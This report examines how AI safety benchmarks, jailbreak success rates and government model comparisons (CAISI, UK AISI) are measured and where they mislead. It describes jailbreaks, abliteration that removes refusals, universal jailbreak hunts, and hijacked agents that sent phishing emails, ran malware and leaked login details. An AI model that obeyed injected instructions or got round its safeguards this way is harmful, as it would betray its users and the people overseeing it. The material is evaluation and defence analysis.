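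In the experiment, the benchmarks correspond to the exam boards and the harm categories to the subjects. The convergent correlation measures how closely different benchmarks' rankings of the models match on the same category. The discriminant correlation measures how closely a benchmark's ranking on that category matches its rankings on other categories. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. A category passes if its convergent correlation is higher than its discriminant correlation.

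| Category | Convergent | Discriminant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | Pass |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | Pass |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | Pass |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | Pass |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | Fail |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | Fail |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | Fail |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | Fail |
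| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | Fail |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | Fail |

Only four of the ten categories passed. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.94, so a failure by 0.03 or less could easily be chance. The last three categories fell short by much more, 0.33 to 0.40. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts that divided the scorers most, they found many grey areas. For example, some scorers penalise any substantial explanation of how data breaches expose private information, while others penalise only step-by-step help. The privacy part of a FORTRESS score is therefore less trustworthy than the part on fraud.

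Almost all the discriminant correlations are high, which suggests that the categories largely measure one general trait, a model's readiness to refuse. A much larger analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found a similar pattern. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found that three factors explain most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are and how they handle harm that depends on context. Safety scores therefore seem to reflect real traits of models, but adding up scores from many categories may provide less independent information than it appears to.

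### What 13 small models can show

The four standard models in the MIT experiment have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none of the 13 is close to the frontier. Three had lost their tendency to refuse. Scorers have less to disagree about when a model refuses nearly everything, so the gaps could be smaller for today's best-protected models. They could also be larger if those models give more partial answers and refusals with long explanations, which scorers disagree about. None of the ten categories covers chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

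No humans graded the answers, so the experiment can't show which scorer was right. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also swapped each scorer as a whole, so they can't tell whether the judge model, its instructions or the cutoff caused the differences.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested the effect of changing only the wording of a grader's instructions. They had four small judge models read records of what AI agents had done and decide whether each agent had broken a written safety policy. Then they reworded the policy, and human annotators checked that its meaning stayed the same. Up to 9.1% of verdicts changed, beyond the changes that occurred when a judge repeated the task with the same wording. Between 18% and 43% of all changed verdicts were about clear cases. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra changes from rewording, so better judges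 may solve part of this problem.

Making the policy more lenient had a much larger effect than rewording it. It changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. The judges were following their instructions in these cases, so two evaluators with competent judges can publish very different rates if one's policy is more lenient than the other's.

### When are attack success rates comparable?

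The number of attempts can distort a comparison even if the judge is perfect. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must refer to the same quantity, which they call conceptual coherence, and each must measure that quantity accurately. They found that research on jailbreaks often compares rates that refer to different quantities, which is like comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate.

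They examined a study by Huang and colleagues that reported an 89% success rate for a new jailbreak and 31% for an existing one. The new method counted as successful if any of 392 responses to a request was harmful. The old method got a single response. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

The same attack on the same model can therefore have a success rate of 1% or 98%. The table shows how quickly the rate grows.

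| Success rate per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 50 attempts | Within 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

These conversions only work if every request has the same chance of success. Suppose one model always answers 1 of 100 requests and never answers the other 99. Its average success rate is 1% per attempt, and still 1% after 392 attempts. If a second model answers each of the 100 requests 1% of the time, an attacker will eventually get answers to nearly all of them. An official who sees only the average rate per attempt can't tell these models apart and should ask for results at several attempt counts.

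Chouldechova and colleagues showed the effect with an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat. They sent it 160 requests from another study, 50 times each, without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The original study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak and 31% for the same requests sent once each without a jailbreak. The two studies' judges were not identical, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

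A success rate can also be misleading if the prompts don't clearly ask for anything harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten "harmful" political prompts from the same study against OpenAI's usage policy. They found that answering would clearly break the policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven and would be acceptable for two. A high success rate on such prompts is poor evidence that a model is dangerous.

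Finally, a judge may make different mistakes with different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are equally unsafe and the judge is right 80% of the time with each, yet their measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The error rates behind the example can be worked out from those figures. Out of 100 responses from each system, 50 are truly harmful:

| | System A | System B |
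|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses the judge catches | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless responses it wrongly flags | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

A buyer would choose System A for no good reason. Such differences occur in practice. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, two judges often mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 for compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. A benchmark that reports only its judge's overall accuracy may have this kind of bias without showing it.

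### The FORTRESS weapons prompts under another protocol

Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security products, tested ten models with the 180 public FORTRESS prompts on CBRNE weapons and 200 prompts of its own (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*). It tried each prompt as written and in two altered forms designed to get past safeguards. Two raters classified each response as safe or unsafe, replacing FORTRESS's judges and rubrics.

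The median success rate across the ten models was 60.3% for the unaltered FORTRESS prompts and 81.1% with the more effective alteration. Neither figure should be compared with an ARS, even though the prompts are the same, because FORTRESS gives partial credit for incomplete answers, whereas raters under the new protocol must mark each answer as safe or unsafe, for a score of 0 or 100. A model that often gives partial answers could therefore look much better or much worse under the new protocol, depending on which partial answers the raters count as unsafe.

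In the study, attacks on Claude Opus 4 succeeded between 2% and 28% of the time, depending on the kind of attack, while those on Mistral Small succeeded between 89% and 96% of the time. Enkrypt AI has a commercial reason to publicise weak safeguards, but that doesn't explain the large gap between models tested under the same procedure.

### Combining benchmarks into one number

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user and over-refusal, with more than 60,000 graded responses. Turning multiple-choice questions into otherwise identical open-ended ones changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on three of the benchmarks. The new format also required a different grading method, so the difference is the combined effect of both changes.

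Gringras then estimated how reliably a composite of the four benchmarks would distinguish between models, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, so the composite could be worthless or quite good. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite this work as having found "near-zero" generalisation across benchmarks, which is a firmer conclusion than the October 2026 version supports. Gringras concludes that a single number like this shouldn't decide whether a model is deployed.

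None of the four benchmarks measures help with weapons or cyberattacks, and a composite of more similar tests might do better. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced such a composite on 1 December, an index of four public evaluations and a new adversarial one. All five are meant to measure how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Before using the index to restrict or buy a model, an official should ask for the five separate results and check whether they agree.

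### What the proposed remedies fix

One remedy is a fixed protocol, in which a single evaluator tests every model with the same prompts, number of attempts and judge. CAISI does this on some tests when it compares Chinese and American models. The testing company Gray Swan does it for a much larger group in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 54 models on chemical and biological misuse and reports the chance that an attack succeeds in one attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's rates are 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones, and Gemini 4 Neon's are 5.7% and 6.2%. A fixed protocol ensures that the rates measure the same thing, but it doesn't correct for a judge that treats one model more harshly, and it may still be a poor match for the threat an official has in mind.

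Gray Swan also runs public contests. In November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4% for the least resistant. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker would need about 231 attempts for an even chance against the most resistant model and 6 against the least resistant. But success varied widely between participants. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. The rate per attempt therefore understates what a skilled attacker can do and overstates what most people can do.

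Evaluators who can't agree on a protocol can at least publish the one they used. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ask for the judge's model and version, its instructions and rubric, the cutoff and the method of combining results, along with the alternatives the evaluator considered. Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that also reports how much a judge's verdicts change after rewording. Chouldechova and colleagues want evaluators to define exactly what counts as a success, including how many attempts an attacker gets. Readers can use these disclosures to recognise an unfair comparison, but they usually can't correct it. For example, if an evaluator recorded only whether any of 392 attempts succeeded, nobody can calculate the success rate for a single attempt.

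Calibration against humans can correct a judge's errors. People grade a sample of each model's responses, which shows how often the judge catches harmful ones and how often it raises a false alarm. The true rate can then be estimated as

(measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For System A in the earlier example, this is (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5. For System B it is (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), which is also 0.5, so the false difference disappears. The correction requires separate human grades for each model, and new ones when a model begins to answer differently. It also assumes the human grades are right, but graders may disagree with each other about privacy and may need specialist knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer about weapons.

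MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, has a general safety benchmark with 12,000 confidential prompts in 12 categories of harm, described in *AILuminate* (2025). A panel of AI judges decides whether each response violates a common standard, and a model's grade depends on how its share of violations compares with that of a reference system.

| Grade | Violations compared with the reference | Violation rate if the reference has 4% |
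|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses, whatever the reference scores | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half as many | Up to 2% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 2% to 6% |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times as many | 6% to 12% |
| Poor | At least 3 times as many | 12% or more |

MLCommons sets the reference at the higher violation rate of the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The standard rises as small open models improve, so a system's grade can fall even if the system doesn't change. Buyers can use the grade to check whether a product keeps up with what is freely available. Grades other than "Excellent" don't show whether that level is safe enough.

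A shared reference also offsets some judge error. If the judges report twice the true number of violations for every system, the ratio between a system's rate and the reference's stays the same. But false alarms make systems look more alike than they are, and *AILuminate* acknowledges that its judges raise many of them because MLCommons designed the panel to miss as few violations as possible. Suppose a system's true violation rate is 2% and the reference's is 4%, a ratio of 0.5, which should earn a "Very Good". If the judges also flag 3% of harmless responses, the measured rates are 4.9% and 6.9%, so the ratio rises to 0.72 and the system gets only a "Good". MLCommons also warns that the uncertainty around a result can span several grades.

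### Comparisons that hold up

Most of these criticisms do not undermine large gaps measured under one protocol. In the Enkrypt AI study, Claude Opus 4's worst result was 28% and Mistral Small's best was 89%. Sampling error with 180 prompts is at most about 7 points either way, and a judge would have to be extraordinarily biased to produce the remaining gap. The large fall in the ARS of Google's models on the FORTRESS leaderboard also holds up, at least as a description of how they respond to those prompts. But GPT 6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are only about two points apart there, too close to justify preferring one over the other.

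Comparing a model with itself is also reasonable when only one thing has changed. MLCommons does this in a separate jailbreak benchmark, which grades each system on the same scale with and without attacks. Of the 39 systems in an early version, MLCommons found none that did better under attack. A developer could test a new safeguard the same way, provided that the judge is equally accurate before and after the change. However, the result still depends on which attacks are used. In an exploratory study for AILuminate, an automated attacker that adapted its prompts to the system raised the prompts' effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

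## US government comparisons of Chinese and American models

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, runs the same tests on Chinese and American models and publishes the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan gave it this job, along with assessing how widely foreign models have spread and what security flaws they have. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which by autumn 2026 was calling it CAISSI.

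The Chinese models in the series are all open-weight and come from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI, which makes GLM). CAISI tested one of them, Kimi K3, jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Published | Chinese models | Subjects of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capability, cost, jailbreaks, hijacking, censorship |
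| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, censorship |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capability, jailbreaks, hijacking |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyber capability |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber capability |

### DeepSeek in 2025

CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

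TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI ran the models locally instead of through the developers' online services. CAISI could only have done this with DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because the weights of the other three aren't public. Any filters in DeepSeek's own app therefore didn't affect the results for its models.

For the jailbreak test, CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of them, while the US reference models complied with 8%. Grading errors alone are unlikely to produce such a large gap. But the US models came from only two companies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had done little better than DeepSeek-R1 on FORTRESS, so CAISI might have found a smaller gap if it had included a Google model.

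CAISI also tested hijacking, the use of prompt injection to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on frontier US models to follow malicious instructions injected by an attacker. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. This result matters most to buyers, because the victim is often the agent's owner.

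A buyer can't work out from a ratio of 12 how often an agent goes wrong. If the ratio compares average hijacking rates, the US rate was at most about 8%, since 12 times anything higher would exceed 100%. The two rates could still be 12% and 1%, or 84% and 7%. If a person approves every payment, an agency might accept an agent that fails 12% of the time under attack, but it would be unlikely to accept one that fails 84% of the time.

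### GLM-5.2's mixed results

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished testing it 22 days later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The results for GLM-5.2's safeguards were mixed.

| Test | GLM-5.2's result |
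|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious cyber requests | Refused most, with or without a public jailbreak |
| 10 tasks in developing exploits (code that attacks a software flaw) | Refused none |
| Sensitive biology questions | Complied more often than US models, less often than other Chinese ones |
| Public hijacking attacks | No successful hijackings |
| Hijacking attacks refined by an automated system | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed US ones |

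For each model, CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and it used one set of cases to pick the best of 31 public hijacking attacks and another to measure that attack's success. Using the same cases for both steps would have made an attack that did well by chance look stronger than it was.

Since a model can comply without giving useful information, CAISI also counted how many relevant keywords each answer contained. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. The biology test measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so, like the FORTRESS rubrics, it counts confident but wrong answers as help.

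CAISI tested the US models through cloud services, with the filters ordinary customers get. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding filters, as a company hosting them itself might. CAISI warns that tests of the Chinese developers' own services could give different results, especially on safeguards. An official deciding whether staff may use Z.ai's chatbot would need a separate test of that service.

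### What a refusal rate tells an official

In its short public summary, CAISI (2026) cautions that people who host GLM-5.2 themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks. One method, abliteration, removes a model's tendency to refuse. CAISI didn't test models altered in this way, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

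The difference between a model that complies with 94% of malicious requests and one that refuses most of them may matter little to skilled criminals, because they can alter the second model to make it comply. Its capability then matters more than its refusal rate. GLM-5.2 could therefore pose a greater misuse risk than R1-0528, even though it refuses more. Criminals can also alter OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the American models in the 2025 comparison. A ransomware analyst quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that attackers can now download GLM-5.2 and build their own versions of the malicious models they used to buy from other criminals.

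Refusal rates are more informative about people who use a model without modifying it. A teenager who asks a chatbot for malware probably won't retrain it after a refusal. An agency that runs GLM-5.2 for its own staff can also benefit from its refusals, as long as nobody tampers with the agency's copy.

CAISI gave its 30 cyber requests a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose because defenders also need help with many cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests but worked on all ten exploit tasks, which were not framed as openly malicious. A sensible criminal wouldn't state a malicious purpose, so the exploit tasks are probably the better guide to what help a criminal could get. With only ten tasks, however, a model that refused 26% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of refusing none (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

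UK AISI similarly reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but that a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusals.

Z.ai took more precautions with its next model, GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August that Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. But people who download a model can run it without the developer's screening and monitoring.

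Anthropic researchers then tested GLM-5.3's safeguards and report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that simple techniques bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the attacks, so the comparison with Claude deserves more caution than the finding that GLM-5.3's protections were weak.

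### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released the model and a few days before its weights were due to become public. They call the results preliminary.

The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. There are 16 possible milestones, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the percentage of available milestones the model reaches across all flaws.

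Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own report from the same month gives scores of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Since GLM-5.2's score varies between the two reports, a difference of two or three points between them means little.

The average does not show an important difference in severity. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. An official worried about attackers taking over computers through the browser should ask how often a model can do this, as well as for its overall score.

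The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable US models. It completed the full attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

One success in ten gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 45%. The success still shows that an open-weight model can sometimes complete such an attack without human help once it has access to the network.

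The simulated network has no defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off security alerts. The designers also made sure that a path to the goal existed. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limit their conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable systems. The lack of defenders also affects what the success rate means for a real company, where a failed attempt might alert the security team and make the next attempt less likely to succeed.

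Both institutes tested the closed US models with their system-level safeguards, such as filters, switched off. This is the right way to compare the models' capabilities, but the public can't use the US models without these safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the tests. A criminal could therefore get Kimi K3's 17 steps of help straight away, but would have to get past the filters to get 28.5 steps from a US model. Kimi K3 was less capable in these tests, but it didn't necessarily pose less misuse risk.

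### What 400 points mean

To combine benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability and each task a difficulty, then finds the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. Only the difference between capability and difficulty affects the chance of success:

odds of success = 10^((capability − difficulty) / 400)

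The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 90% chance means odds of 9. If one model scores 400 points more than another, its odds of success on any given task are ten times as high, though its probability of success is not, since that could exceed 100%.

CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the model at 800 points for overall capability and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving a task, its odds are 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11, so GPT-5.5's are about 1.57, a probability of 1.57 / 2.57 = 61%.

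| Weaker model's chance | With 400 more points | With 460 more points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 12% |
| 10% | 53% | 61% |
| 50% | 91% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% | 99% |

The same gap therefore makes a large difference on tasks that are hard for the weaker model and very little on tasks that are easy for it. For an easy task, such as writing a phishing email, a model hundreds of points behind the frontier may be just as useful to a criminal.

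Each of the two scores has a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If their errors are independent, the gap is between about 420 and 500 points, and GPT-5.5's odds are 11 to 18 times as high. Kimi K3's cyber score has a wider margin of error than other models' because it is based only on ExploitBench.

The conversion doesn't work for average benchmark scores. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%. Those are odds of 2.4 and 0.47, which differ by a factor of only 5. One reason is that an average includes very easy and very hard puzzles, on which even a large change in the odds hardly changes the success rate. The models may also differ less in hacking than they do across the five subjects that CAISI combined.

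The scale doesn't show at what score a model becomes dangerous. To make the scores easier to interpret, CAISI converts them into months behind the US frontier. It estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks suggested about two. UK AISI puts the lag of recent open-weight models in cyber capability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates a lag for GLM-5.3 within UK AISI's recent range.

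For officials responsible for defence, the lag may be the most useful number in these comparisons, because they can use it to estimate how long utilities and software companies have to prepare before criminals can download models as capable as today's best closed ones. The lag can mislead if progress is uneven. UK AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the big jump in cyber capability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

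### From test results to restrictions

In the announcement of the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that the weakness of DeepSeek's models showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His conclusion about foreign AI goes well beyond the evidence, which came from tests of three models from one company. Lutnick also treated poor performance and poor security as parts of the same weakness. Both are drawbacks for a buyer, but poor security raises misuse risk while poor performance lowers it, because a less capable model gives an attacker less help.

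Representative Darin LaHood hoped the DeepSeek results would win more bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. The hijacking result supports the bill better than the jailbreak result, since banning DeepSeek from government devices would protect the government's own data but wouldn't stop criminals from using the model elsewhere. CAISI has also signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI.

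*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official who led its AI diplomacy, sets out a more ambitious plan. CAISI would first test Chinese models regularly and publish the results. About $60 million a year would be enough to fund this. NIST would then work with American developers on standards for jailbreaks, hijacking, hidden backdoors and political bias. NIST can't make such standards binding, but agencies could write them into contracts, as the Defense Department did with NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive information. The main targets would be cloud providers and coding platforms. Microsoft is the only major provider to publicly claim it tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, and its documentation now leaves customers to evaluate the risks of models that Microsoft doesn't sell directly.

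Finally, the Commerce Department could use its powers over foreign technology to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese services. The plan cites two precedents. In 2024, the department banned the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law could force the company to cooperate with the intelligence services. That ban didn't depend on the quality of the software, so a similar ban on Chinese models wouldn't need CAISI's test results. In January 2025, the department restricted Chinese connected vehicles as a whole category. Test results could help determine which models and uses a similar rule on AI would cover.

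The plan rejects an immediate general ban, partly because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. For the same reason, the narrower restrictions could protect American companies from unreliable agents and insecure code but wouldn't stop a ransomware gang abroad from running the models without an American host.

### Objections and replies

Critics can object that CAISI tests selectively. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and its first comparison included no Google models. CAISI's reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro had no safeguard results, although it later tested DeepSeek V4's safeguards to compare them with GLM-5.2's.

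CAISI has answered part of this objection. It committed to its benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance, so it couldn't drop those on which the Chinese model did well. It has also published results that favour Chinese developers. V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* makes the opposite complaint about selection, that evaluators elsewhere have concentrated on American models. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model that UK AISI assessed individually.

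The same article claims that, on current evidence, no Chinese model would come close to meeting its proposed standards. GLM-5.2's hijacking results make this doubtful, at least for that model. The standards are supposed to apply to models from every country, so if they required safeguards that users can't remove, American open-weight models would probably fail too.

A second objection is that politicians control what the public sees. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the government for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated, according to the former official. CAISI's publications later reportedly stopped. The Commerce Department, which is in charge of the tests, also wants to promote American AI, as Lutnick's statement shows.

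Joint testing with allies is the best reply so far. Foreign governments can't easily dismiss a finding as American protectionism if an allied institute helped to produce it, and a partner could publish its own results if the US government published nothing. Japan's AI safety institute evaluated GLM-5.3 itself and found the model's ability to develop exploits to be more than twice its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). But allies may share the US government's suspicion of China, so joint tests protect better against mistakes and suppressed results than against bias in choosing which models to test.

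The strongest argument against broad restrictions is that open models are useful. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that excellent open-source models "should be used". UK AISI says open models let organisations keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to their work and rely on a version that no supplier can change or withdraw. Open models can also be much cheaper. UK AISI estimates that one full run of its simulated network attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6, a saving available both to security teams testing their own networks and to intruders.

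Supporters of restrictions reply that running a model locally doesn't make it trustworthy. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This is a good reason to keep the model away from defence software, but a weaker reason to stop a hospital using it to summarise documents on an isolated computer. A procurement rule could treat these uses differently, whereas a ban on hosting Chinese models would apply to both if the hospital relied on an American cloud provider.

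## The UK AI Security Institute's measure of how long safeguards hold

Besides attack success rates, UK AISI, a partner in the Kimi K3 test, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards that works across many harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), published that December, gives some of the results.

Testers look for universal jailbreaks because a serious project, such as building a weapon, needs many answers. Someone who needs ten answers and has an independent 50% chance of getting each one has about a 0.1% chance (0.5¹⁰) of getting all ten. With a universal jailbreak, the same person gets nearly all of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of Anthropic's filters, uses a similar model of a multi-step project to argue that safeguards can greatly reduce uplift even if they sometimes fail.

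### Ten minutes and seven hours

The institute's own specialists test the safeguards, usually in partnership with the model's developer. They pose as attackers and try to extract answers that break the developer's policy. They reach the model through an API, the connection that software companies use to build a model into their products. Sometimes they test a model before its release, or a version with different safeguards from the public one, so a published time may not apply to the product the public uses.

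They have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested. How long it took varied enormously.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Two recent models from different developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | More than ten times as long |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological ones | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
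| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

In the first comparison, the tester defeated the older model's safeguards with a publicly known flaw but had to develop a new attack for the newer model. Finding the newer model's jailbreak took about 40 times as long. The finished jailbreaks worked on 98% of requests to the older model and 89% of requests to the newer one, so an official who saw only these percentages would think the safeguards had hardly improved.

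A model's safeguards can be stronger for some subjects than for others. A developer may build extra monitoring for biological requests alone, which leaves the model's other protections no stronger than before. The AI Security Institute says that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to defend, because the developer can block more requests without annoying legitimate users. A minister who hears that a model's safeguards held for five hours therefore needs to know which kind of request was tested.

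Public accounts of the report left out some of this detail. The government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that "huge strides are being made", and UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable* (2025) described a "roughly 40-fold improvement". Both also mentioned that every system remained vulnerable. But the 40-fold figure compares two unnamed models on biological misuse and isn't an industry average, and seven hours is still less than an expert's working day.

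More capable models aren't automatically harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a science test with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Differences in test scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.097). In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at the institute, attributes the improvements in safeguards to engineering investment. If Davies is right, officials can't count on the next generation of models being harder to break unless developers also spend money on safeguards.

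### The principles for evaluating safeguards

The times don't show whether a model's protections are good enough. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out five steps a developer can follow to find out.

1. The developer states the requirement. For example, it can turn a usage policy against cyberattacks into the claim that safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out with the model. It should also say which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
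2. It describes its planned safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful answers, others keep dangerous people from using the system at all, and maintenance safeguards keep both kinds working as attacks change.
3. It collects evidence, such as results from red-teaming, existing sets of prompts or automated attacks. Outside parties should gather some of this evidence or check what the developer has gathered.
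4. It plans regular reassessments, because a new jailbreak can make protections inadequate that were sufficient at release.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim in the first step. The institute recommends showing this reasoning to outside reviewers and publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

A developer could follow all five steps and still set itself an easy requirement, and the steps don't include a minimum number of hours. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, some of them from the institute, show how a hypothetical developer could use testers' hours to estimate harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

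The developer first asks specialists to write a representative set of harmful requests. Each tester then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots the number of requests the tester has completed against the time spent. The developer grades every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Constant account bans would make these results erratic, so testers keep their accounts and receive a time penalty whenever the system would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account to set the size of the penalty.

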